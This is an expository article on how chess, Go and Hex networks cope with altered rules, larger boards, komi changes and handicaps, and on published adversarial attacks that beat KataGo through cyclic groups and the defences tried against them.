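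In the positions with many knights, the network's strategy seems to have disappeared entirely. Its move was one of Stockfish's ten choices about 14% of the time. By a rough count, White would have around 70 legal moves with nine knights and three rooks, so picking legal moves at random would give about the same result.

### Full games, and ratings that do not compare

Mészáros and colleagues then entered the network in three tournaments against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels (0 to 4 out of 20). Every pair of players met 100 times.

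| Game | Place out of 6 | Share of points (%) | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61 | 88 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36 | −110 |
| Horde | 6th | 15 | −350 |

The 198-point difference between the network's two ratings doesn't measure how much weaker it is at Chess960, because the ratings in each tournament are set to average zero. If all six players became 200 points weaker, their ratings wouldn't change. If only the network became weaker, the difference would understate its decline, because that decline would also lower the average from which its rating is measured.

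Rating gaps between two players in the same tournament don't have this problem. The network was rated 115 points above level 2 of Stockfish at standard chess and 124 points below it at Chess960, a relative loss of 239 points. Against the other four levels, the loss was between 224 and 253 points. The gap between Stockfish's levels 0 and 4 hardly changed (458 points in one tournament and 467 in the other), so the two rating scales seem to be about the same size. The network lost roughly 240 points relative to an engine that searches. This is not a transfer gap, which would have to be measured against a similar network trained on Chess960.

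Stockfish, at full strength, played the first ten moves for both sides of these Chess960 games before the network took over, so unfamiliar first moves can't explain the loss. The positions after those ten moves must still have differed from ordinary middlegames in ways that affected the network's play.

Horde changes chess more drastically. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Standard Stockfish cannot pursue that goal, so the network played versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine built for variants, and its Horde ratings cannot be compared with the others. The network won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper's text reports 76 wins as Black, but its results table and the 15% score fit 76 wins in total, which would leave 45 as Black. The network apparently did somewhat better as Black, with ordinary pieces and a new goal, than as White, with a mass of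 pawns and the usual goal. This may be because capturing pieces is useful in both standard chess and Horde.

On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, the network earned similar ratings in the two games, 1550 at standard chess with very short time limits and 1571 at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well in both games, while human players rely on memorised openings and so are also weaker at Chess960. This may be part of the explanation, but the network earned the two ratings against different opponents. The average opponent was rated 1572 at standard chess and 2041 at Chess960, and the share of games against humans rose from 14% at standard chess to 57% at Chess960. The network's score fell from 44.5% to 30%.

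Those averages can also mislead. By the Elo formula, a 30% score against opponents with an average rating of 2041 would suggest a strength of about 1890, far above the network's rating of 1571. Both figures can be right if the opponents varied widely, because losing to a very strong program barely lowers a rating, however much that program raises the average. The network's ratings put it above 48.5% of players at standard chess and 42.9% at Chess960. Because the two pools of players differ this much, the nearly equal ratings are poor evidence that the network lost no strength at Chess960.

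On Lichess, the network also had a weakness in standard chess. Its only input is the current board, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which lets either player claim a draw. It drew 41% of its short standard games there. More training on the same input would not enable it to detect repetitions.

### Castling and engine tournaments in Chess960

Chess960 keeps castling, although the king and rooks may start on unusual squares. The king always starts between the rooks, and after castling, the king and rook stand where they would in ordinary chess. In *Chess960 Superhumans!*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2021) analysed an engine game in which Black's king began on g8, the square it normally reaches by castling, and could still castle to the other side if g8 became unsafe.

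Programmers can add Chess960's castling rule to an engine's search, but the network may not have an input that describes it. In November 2020, Nay Lin Tun's *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!* reported that Leela was the only unbeaten entrant in the Chess960 event of the Top Chess Engine Championship. A participant in the thread quoted a Leela developer, who said the network had seen some Chess960 positions but had not been adapted to the game. Leela went unbeaten even though its input did not show, for example, which of the opponent's rooks still had the right to castle.

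The run was also less impressive than it sounded. Another participant pointed out that Leela had drawn all six of its games against Ethereal, although it was 200 Elo points stronger at ordinary chess. With that advantage, it would be expected to score about 4.6 points, but it scored 3. Laskos wrote that older Leela networks had been more than 50 Elo points worse at Chess960. A later post in the continuation of Nay Lin Tun's thread reported six losses after 32 games.

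Stockfish had recently added a small neural network, trained without any Chess960, to its evaluation. The same critic of Leela's record said, without giving figures, that this had made Stockfish much stronger at ordinary chess but hardly any stronger at Chess960. If he was right, most of what the network had learned was useful only in the positions that ordinary openings lead to. Both projects have since replaced the networks they used in 2020, so these results don't show how well either engine plays today.

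### What new rules do to old judgement

Tomašev and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero network for each rule change. They also compared the opening moves that these networks produce before any search, which gives a rough idea of how far habits from ordinary chess would mislead a player.

They first needed to count how many moves a network is seriously considering. If it gives move *i* the probability *pᵢ*, the count is

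*m* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)

A network that splits its probability equally among three moves has *m* = 3. They then combined the suggestions of the ordinary network and the variant's network, taking the larger of the two probabilities for each move and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The number of extra moves that an ordinary player must consider is

additional = *m*(combined) − *m*(ordinary)

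Suppose the network for ordinary chess splits its probability equally between two moves, and the network for the variant splits its probability equally between two different moves. The combined count is 4, so a player used to ordinary chess has two more moves to consider. If both networks split their probability equally between the same two moves, the player has no extra moves to consider.

The answer depends heavily on the rule. When pawns can move only one square at a time, the new network gives four opening moves a combined probability of 60%, compared with 13% from the ordinary network. When pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, both networks' favourite first move is to push the queen's pawn two squares. The number of additional moves under this rule is −1.8, meaning that the ordinary player considers more first moves than necessary.

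Tomašev and colleagues also compared whole openings, using the average of log *p*(*s*) − log *q*(*s*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the variant's network and the ordinary network give to a sequence of moves *s*. The average was 2.5 when stalemate counts as a win, 13.2 without castling and 20.3 when pawns can move only one square at a time. A value of 13.2 means that a typical opening from the variant is about half a million times less likely under the ordinary network than under the variant's network, which is a factor of about two per half-move over 20 half-moves. This figure exaggerates the difference in judgement, because the ordinary network gives some of its probability to castling, which a search with the new rules would immediately rule out.

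A player's sense of piece values may also become inaccurate when the rules change. Tomašev and colleagues estimated these values by predicting the results of 10,000 fast games from each side's piece counts.

| Game | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

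When pawns can move sideways, giving up a knight for two pawns is a slightly good trade, but a player using ordinary piece values would count it as a loss worth one pawn. Such a player would know every rule of the new game and still lose by making exchanges that are sensible in ordinary chess. In chess without castling, the ordinary values would still work quite well.

### When the opponent is what changes

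In piece-odds chess, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The rules stay the same, and the missing piece changes the board less than three queens a side would. The main change is that the opponent is weaker than Leela. In self-play the opponent is always as strong, and a player who starts a knight down against an equal should lose. Nearly every move then has about the same hopeless evaluation, and the search may choose one that leads to exchanges, which help the side with more material. Against a human, who makes mistakes, a move that keeps the game complicated is often better, even if a perfect reply would refute it.

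Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting called contempt, which accounts for the difference in strength between the players. The network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the search adjusts those predictions to fit a rating difference that the user enters. Sadler compares this to telling Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the openings with the best winning chances. Contempt doesn't change the network's own move suggestions, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions for it to take effect.

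Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) describes the first public bot based on this idea. The bot used an ordinary network and assumed a strength of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human. The developers estimated that it would perform at about 2600 in five-minute games, despite starting without a knight.

Contempt, a setting that changes the assumed opponent, worked less well as more pieces were removed. It cannot correct a network's misjudgement of the board. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the ordinary networks were worst without their bishops. They played as if the bishops were still on the board and neglected the resulting weaknesses around their pawns.

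More searching usually makes a chess program stronger, but Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that it helped Leela only up to a point at queen odds, where Leela starts without its queen. Joshi measured how often Leela beat a fixed opponent at these odds, first with the standard search and then with a modified one.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search (%) | Wins with modified search (%) |
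|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 37 |
| 800 | 35 | 58 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 82 |

Suppose Leela evaluates a move that sets a trap. The opponent's natural reply loses, but a reply that is harder to find refutes the trap. At first the search mostly tries the natural reply, so the trap looks promising. With more time it finds the refutation, spends nearly all its later simulations there and rejects the trap. That is correct against a perfect player, but there is a good chance that a human would miss the refutation and lose.

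Joshi's version stops adjusting the opponent's replies after a set number of visits, *N*. From then on, it picks each reply *a* at random with probability

*P*(*a*) = *n*(*a*) / *N*

where *n*(*a*) is how many of the first *N* visits went to that reply. If *N* is 5 and the natural reply got four of those visits, the search will continue to assume that the opponent goes wrong 80% of the time, however long it runs. It still searches Leela's own moves in full. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points against human players online. The network had not lost the skill needed for these games, or at least not all of it, since a better model of the opponent more than tripled the win rate at 20,000 positions.

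### Training networks for odds

The other improvement was fine-tuning. The team trained existing Leela networks further on knight-odds games, in which Leela with contempt played an engine set up to imitate a strong human (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the bots, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each such network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Starting from random settings would have taken millions. Most of what the networks had learned about ordinary chess must therefore have remained useful when they were a piece down.

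The fine-tuned network played an unofficial 18-game match at knight odds against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each and 10 seconds added per move. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result at this speed was by another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three matches against grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero (2025) reports a similar success against grandmaster Liang, with 6 wins, 7 draws and 1 loss, and credits the specialised network. The opponents and time limits differed between these matches, and the team was also changing the opening book and other settings, so the results don't show how much the fine-tuning alone contributed.

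Leela performed much worse at rook odds when its opponents had more time to think. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports 31 games in which Leela gave rook odds and players had 90 minutes each. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against a field with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. In three-minute games at the same odds, its performance rating against players from the world's top 50 was 2909. The post puts the gap at about 600 points, compared with the usual estimate of 500 between games at these two speeds. Leela's results at odds depend on human errors, and people make fewer of them when they have time to think. In all five of Leela's losses in Jerusalem, the opponent's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

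The team had trained the network used in Jerusalem on knight odds, rook odds and other handicaps together, including knight odds in Chess960. The post estimates that a human needs a rating about 100 points higher for an even match in Chess960 than in standard chess. That difference combines Leela's loss of skill with the human's, and later evidence about people will help separate the two.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. It had no network trained for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds. In the first 300 blitz games against strong titled players, it scored over 86%. The organisers then added a second per move to the three-minute limit. At this slower limit, grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat Leela 20–14, international master Felix Xie came next closest, losing 25–32, and nobody else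 scored much above 30%. What the network learned at rook odds evidently extended to a much larger handicap, though no one has compared it with a network trained for queen against knight.

Fine-tuning also made the networks depend on White being the side that gives odds, as it always was in their new training games. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of these games, explained in Kaufman's thread that the players should never switch colours, so that the network learns odds play for one side and human play for the other. When Leela gives odds as Black, the bot therefore has to run a special version of the program that swaps the colours before the network evaluates the position.

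## Go programs on other board sizes and scoring conditions

Go's rules work on a board of any size, so board size gives a natural scale for how far a position lies from the training games, which altered chess lacks. Researchers can take a program trained on boards up to 19x19, test it on 21x21, 25x25 and 40x40, and see at what size its play breaks down.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19x19. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores the points that their stones occupy or surround. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi, typically 7.5. A much weaker player takes Black and starts with several handicap stones on the board, and komi usually drops to 0.5.

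### Why some networks cannot run on another board

*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes a 9x9 Go program whose output layer works only on that board size. This fully connected layer takes two numbers for each of the 81 points and has 82 outputs, one for each point and one for passing, so it has 13,284 weights. A 19x19 board would need 261,364, and training on 9x9 provides no values for the additional weights.

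Most of such a network consists of convolutional filters, which can be applied to a board of any size. In *Someone made LZ weights files for board sizes 9-25*, the Go player bernds reports that somebody had written a program to convert the networks of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, from 19x19 to other sizes. The 21x21 version easily beat bernds, a good amateur. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that the output layer was the main obstacle to playing on a slightly larger board.

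KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, can run on a board of any size because its network also uses a convolutional layer for the move probabilities (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Wu, its developer, points out in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)* that KataGo may still play badly on boards larger than those it trained on, because it learned to find good moves only on smaller ones.

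### How much of a large board the network can take in

In Wu's design, the first layer combines information from up to two points away, and each later block of layers extends this range by another two. After six blocks, the output at a point can depend on stones up to 14 points away, but opposite edges of a 19x19 board are 18 points apart. KataGo's developers warn in *Extra Networks* that one six-block network has too few layers to connect information across the whole board and may be unusually weak when very large groups fight. Twenty blocks extend the range to 42 points, which covers a 29x29 board but not a 50x50 one. Even when the range covers the board, a network trained only on boards up to 19x19 has had no examples of how stones more than 18 points apart affect each other.

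KataGo connects distant parts of the board through global pooling. At a few places in the network, a layer computes the average and maximum of some features over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point. In training runs of about two days, a network without most of this pooling ended up 176 Elo points weaker on 19x19. Transformer blocks can also connect distant parts of the board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that adding them raised a program's win rate in 19x19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9%.

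Pooling also has to allow for board size, because an average over 81 points means something different from an average over 361. For a board of width *b*, Wu multiplies one set of averages by

(*b* − 14) / 10

and, in the part of the network that predicts the result and the score, another set by

[(*b* − 14)² − 10] / 100

The second formula grows with the square of the width because possible scores do too. Its value never exceeds 0.15 between 9x9 and 19x19, but it reaches 2.15 at 29x29, about 14 times the largest value in training, and 6.66 at 40x40. The network may still give sensible answers for such values, but it was never trained on them. Score estimates would probably be among the first outputs to go wrong.

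### KataGo beyond 19x19

Wu's training games used every board size from 9x9 to 19x19. Larger sizes came up more often, and 19x19 made up more than a third of games at first and up to two thirds later. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu reports a shorter run on 19x19 boards alone. It learned slightly more slowly at first than training on mixed sizes, but ended up slightly stronger on 19x19, with its lead still growing. He concluded that much of the learning is shared between board sizes.

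In 2020 the KataGo project released a version for boards up to 29x29, using networks that had never trained on boards larger than 19x19. In the release notes, *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, the developer wrote that most of these networks seemed "very, very strong still". He expected better play at 21x21 than at 29x29, and thought the networks might misjudge exact scores and the survival of huge groups. These were his impressions, without match results, and there was no large-board specialist to compare the networks with. He also found that they would "say really crazy things" at 40x40 and above.

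The project's later judgements were harsher. KataGo's developers warned in April 2025 release notes that the default networks behave "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25x25. *Extra Networks* reports that nonsensical behaviour starts at board sizes in the 30s. Neither source gives measurements for the official networks alone.

A hobbyist called Friday9i started from KataGo's official networks and trained a network for large boards on three consumer graphics cards for over a year. About 85% of the training data came from ordinary KataGo games and 15% from games on large boards, eventually up to 50x50. In March 2025, Friday9i described how the official networks play at each board size in the forum thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, and gave results from matches of about 400 games.

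| Board | How the official networks play, according to Friday9i | Lead of the large-board network (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 19x19 | At full strength | About 25 |
| 25x25 | Strongly | About 200 |
| 29x29 | With occasional errors, such as passing too early | About 600 |
| 30x30 to 40x40 | With frequent errors | Large, but no figure |
| Above 40x40 | With major mistakes unless a person supervises | Large, but no figure |

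At 29x29 the large-board network won 395 games, drew 1 and lost 9, a lead of about 650 Elo points. These matches come close to measuring a transfer gap, because one network had trained for the target boards. At 25x25 the official network would score about 24% against the large-board network, so a good deal of its skill extends six lines beyond its training. At 29x29 it would score 2% or 3%. The 25-point Elo lead at 19x19 may be chance, since 400 games are too few to reliably detect such a small difference.

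Longer games could account for part of the increase. One participant in bernds's thread argued that a better player's advantage accumulates faster than luck as the number of moves grows. If the number of moves is proportional to the board's area, a 29x29 game has 2.3 times as many as a 19x19 game, and the same advantage per move should count about 1.5 times as much, turning a 25-point lead into one of about 40. Nearly all of the 600 points must therefore come from a larger gap in quality of play.

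The figures are Friday9i's own. *Extra Networks* describes the version released in May 2025 as "many hundreds of Elo" stronger on board sizes in the high 20s, but it cites the same forum post for details, so it is weak independent confirmation. The specialist was still improving on the largest boards. At 50x50, with 100 positions searched per move, the March 2025 version beat the one from six months earlier by 398 games to 2. A comparison with the earlier version would have made the official networks look better than they were.

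Friday9i was surprised that the official networks play quite well on 7x50 boards. These boards are long but have only 350 points, fewer than a standard board, and every point is within four lines of an edge. On a 35x35 board, 225 of the 1,225 points are further from every edge than any point on a 19x19 board. The official networks may evaluate each area mainly from the stones and edges around it, and make mistakes where training included nothing similar. Their training also included some rectangular boards, so narrow boards were not entirely new to them.

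The remedy so far has been more training on the new board sizes. In May 2026, KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, still directed users to special networks for 9x9 and for boards larger than 19x19. The project released transformer-based networks that summer, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a page by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. All the results above come from earlier networks.

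### What specialists forget

A network fine-tuned for one board size can also beat KataGo's official networks on a size they were trained on. By Wu's published board-size weights, only about one training game in a hundred was on 9x9. In 2023 the project released a network fine-tuned on 9x9 for several months, using varied openings, professional games and positions that the main networks had misjudged. According to the release notes, *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the new network was sometimes as much as 200 Elo points stronger than the main networks in fast games.

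The gap at 9x9 is about the same as the gap at 25x25, a size the official networks had never trained on. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the developers found that the 9x9 result depended heavily on the choice of openings and the amount of search, and frequent draws between strong programs shrink differences on small boards. Still, a board size that comes up rarely in training can leave about as much room for improvement as one that never comes up.

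The 9x9 network's gains came with losses on 19x19. It still runs on the larger board, but the developers write that its evaluations there have become less accurate and less fair, and that it seems to have forgotten some important joseki (standard sequences of moves in a corner). They also expect it to be worse in large fights. They published no 19x19 matches, so the size of the loss is unknown. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. Further training adjusts the same weights that held the old skill, and nothing preserves that skill if it isn't needed for the new data.

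Friday9i's large-board network trained for longer and showed no measurable loss of strength on 19x19. The most likely reason is that most of its data still came from ordinary games, whereas the 9x9 network's data included only a tiny number of games on other boards, from 7x7 to 11x11. Similarly, when Wu trained KataGo on a single famous Go problem, he kept 30% of the games ordinary so that the network would stay effective at normal Go. He describes this in *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that backed the project. Nobody has run a controlled experiment to test the effect of mixing in ordinary games, which would involve training two copies of a network for 9x9, one with some 19x19 games and one without.

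*Extra Networks* also offers a network from a short test run in 2020 that trained on many rectangular boards, none larger than 15x15. The developers expect it to be weak on 19x19 for a Go program, but possibly very strong compared with human amateurs, "by sheer extrapolation". If it is weak on 19x19, the cause could be either the unfamiliar board size or the fact that it had far less training than the main networks.

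### A controlled test in Hex

Hex provides a better controlled comparison. Players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. In *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex*, Gao, Yan and colleagues trained one network on games from 13x13 boards and another on games from 9x9 boards. The games came from existing Hex programs, mainly MoHex 2.0, so the networks learned by imitation rather than self-play.

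Gao and colleagues then put each network into MoHex's search, without further training, and played the resulting program against the ordinary MoHex 2.0 on five board sizes. Each match used every possible opening move twice, once for each side, for a total of 162 to 338 games. The networks predict good moves and the value of each move. In the last column, the search used only the network's move predictions and evaluated positions with MoHex's own method.

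| Board | Wins after training on 13x13 (%) | Wins after training on 9x9 (%) | Wins after training on 9x9, move predictions only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| 10x10 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 70.5 |
| 11x11 | 76.4 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| 12x12 | 75.7 | 58.0 | 67.4 |
| 13x13 | 74.9 | 54.1 | 63.5 |

The network trained on 13x13 lost little or nothing on smaller boards. On 9x9, its win rate was five percentage points below that of the network trained there, a difference that could easily be chance in matches of 162 games. The network trained on 9x9 showed a clear gap on 13x13, where its win rate was 21 percentage points below that of the 13x13 network, or about 160 Elo points against the same opponent. The size of this gap is uncertain because the 9x9 network's win rate on 13x13 varied between 35% and 54% during training.

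Moving to a smaller board may be easier than moving to a larger one because a large Hex board can contain a small one. If the players' stones already fill the extra rows along their own sides, the remaining cells form a smaller game. Training on 13x13 could therefore include situations much like those on 9x9, whereas no 9x9 game can include a wide-open 13x13 board.

The last column shows that the network's move predictions carried over to larger boards better than its value estimates did. Using the values as well as the moves helped on 9x9 but hurt from 11x11 upwards, by nine percentage points on 13x13. This makes sense, because good moves often depend on nearby stones, while the value of a position depends on the whole board. Wu likewise expected KataGo's score estimates to become unreliable on large boards.

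Fine-tuning quickly recovered the lost strength. After ten passes through the 13x13 data, the network first trained on 9x9 won 72.4% of its games against MoHex 2.0. A network that started from random weights needed more than 40 passes to do as well. The 9x9 training clearly helped on 13x13, though it was not enough on its own.

### Programs trained at one komi

A program can also fail on an ordinary board when the scoring changes. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) write in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* that programs such as Leela Zero, trained only at a komi (the points White gets for moving second) of 7.5, cannot be used at 6.5 and play badly in handicap games. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who created Leela Zero, co-wrote the paper.

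Suppose a game is nearly over and White is 7 points behind on the board. White wins by half a point if komi is 7.5 but loses by half a point if it is 6.5. Leela Zero's network has no input for komi, so it gives the same evaluation in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. This raises λ, the error of the best joint predictor, in the inequality that Ben-David and colleagues proved. More training would not help unless the network's inputs or outputs also changed.

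The effect of changing komi from 7.5 depends on how close the game is. In the forum thread *Include warning on LeelaZero analysis when not 7.5 komi*, one participant thought that Leela Zero's analysis would be only a little wrong at 6.5. A one-point change affects only games that are almost even. When komi falls to 0.5, as it does in handicap games, Leela Zero misjudges who is ahead across a seven-point range of scores.

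Handicap stones cause a second problem, which Leela also had in chess at piece odds. The program rates nearly every move as equally lost, and Wu writes that programs trained like AlphaZero then "lose any idea of how to play". In *Experimental LeelaZero*, a player called jokkebk posted a 2018 handicap game in which a Leela Zero bot played like a beginner. He believed that the bot was already using an unofficial version of the program that allowed different komi values.

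In *Handicap go with LZ variable komi*, a hobbyist reports that that version did beat GNU Go, a weak, older conventional program, in seven of ten games while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### Varying komi in training

Morandin and colleagues changed what the network predicts. In place of a single chance of winning, their program SAI estimates two numbers for each position. One, α, is the expected lead on the board in points, and the other, β, is how certain that lead is. The chance of winning is then

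*P*(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + *k*)))

where *k* is komi, positive for White and negative for Black. In the example above, White has α = −7. If β is 2, White's chance is 73% at a komi of 7.5 and 27% at 6.5, and the program gets both figures from one evaluation.

To learn α and β, the network needs games at many komi values. Starting from an empty board with a komi of 40 would produce strange and useless games, because one side would be hopelessly behind from the first move. Morandin and colleagues therefore started new games from self-play positions in which one side was ahead, and changed komi to make the chances even.

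On a 9x9 board, Morandin and colleagues tested three strong SAI networks against a weaker one that they rated above strong amateurs but below professionals. The strong networks won 97% of games at normal komi, 84% when they gave away 4 extra points, 64% at 6 points and 16% at 8. With two handicap stones and a komi of 0.5, only one of the three won any games. Some decline is inevitable because giving away points makes any game harder. The tests didn't include a network trained at only one komi, so they don't show how much the varied training contributed.

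KataGo receives komi as an input. In an early version of Wu's training, 95% of games had a komi close to 7, and the other 5% used a much wider spread. Separately, a random 5% of games were handicap games, in which Black got up to three free moves on a 19x19 board. In nine out of ten of these, the program raised komi to make the game fair, so White had to play from far behind in only about one training game in 200. KataGo also predicts the final score and favors moves that improve it, so its search can still rank moves when they all look lost. Wu says this made KataGo popular for handicap games, though he gives no match results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the same network can still lose to unusual strategies in ordinary games.

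In kill-all Go, an extreme form of handicap game, Black starts with 17 to 20 stones and tries to keep the entire board, while White wins if one group survives anywhere. According to *Extra Networks*, a developer called hzyhhzy fine-tuned a KataGo network for this game and modified the program to run it. The network should also work in the ordinary program, but only if the user sets komi to 20 instead of the natural value, which would be close to 360 because White needs to save just one group. The modified program encodes komi differently, and a setting of 20 makes the ordinary program give the network the input it was trained on.

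## Gaps inside the game: Go positions that self-play missed, and Nim

KataGo can also lose at ordinary Go, on a 19x19 board with the rules and komi it trained on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe a program they trained to find KataGo's mistakes. The program won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. The same program played over 2,300 games against all comers on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

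KataGo's losses to this program show that KataGo has weaknesses at the game it learned. Failures at altered chess or on oversized Go boards could not show this, because the task itself had changed.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker, a small network that started with random weights. They trained it in much the same way as KataGo, but its opponent in every game was a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not copy it. When searching ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. A random network would lose every game to the finished KataGo, so they began with an early version and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo could do.

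The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, would pass when it predicted a win by about 135 points, and then lose by an average of 86. It lost because it had left some of its opponent's hopeless stones in its territory, and under the scoring rules it had trained on, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. After the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, the attack never worked again.

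A second attacker was trained against this repaired version of KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacker found a different method, which also works against the unrepaired version.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

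The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. But KataGo clearly lost most of its games even with ten million simulations a move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The method depends on a cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a closed loop around a few enemy stones. In a typical game, the attacker plays so badly that within ten moves KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. The attacker then sets up a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker meanwhile surrounds from outside. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it, and someone who had played Go for a few months might find a saving move. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere, and the attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it.

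More search helps KataGo up to a point. Wang and colleagues tested it on the last winnable position from each of ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the attacker. With 1,600 simulations, the number used in those games, it chose a losing move every time. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the attacker later trained against KataGo using more search, and learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million simulations a move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

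People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo with no connection to the team. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start so large that a professional who received it would almost never lose.

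Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other players used the method against several more leading programs. The attacker itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program. Other programs share KataGo's weakness, but an attack needs some adjustment to work reliably on each one.

### How the network misjudges a ring

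KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it loses this way. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that form a loop instead of branching like a tree, and that such groups are normally very rare. The network may have learned to count the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information could travel all the way round, and the network might count the same points twice.

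Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The best moves and the likely winner were the same in both, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The network's internal signals were fairly similar at layer 25 of about 40. At layer 26, a few channels (each a map with one value for every point on the board) differed strongly, two or three of them over the whole board. When the ring was broken in both positions, these channels showed nothing unusual.

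The same channels differed between the original network and a version trained on cyclic positions, which suggests they are involved in the error. The error may start earlier, though, because the two versions began to diverge around layer 21. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether changing the channels would make KataGo play better, so they haven't shown that the channels cause the error.

Getting stronger at ordinary Go did not protect KataGo from attacks that beat the finished program, which worked less well on a much earlier and weaker version. Wang and colleagues think that the earlier version was no better at detecting the danger but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group.

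### Three attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win a game when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker against the new version. It still won by capturing cyclic groups, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move.

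Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing training, in which the share of games starting from special positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

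They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's training as a share of the program's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
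| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The May 2024 version had also trained on positions from the attacks that beat the December version. It lost more often, but to a different attacker, so this doesn't show that the extra training made it worse.

After nine rounds of training against attacks, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against. But each new attacker changed the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it, and KataGo had to learn the defence again. A person would barely notice these differences and could defend the same way each time, by capturing the stones inside the ring. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both sides using 4,096 simulations a move, it lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points.

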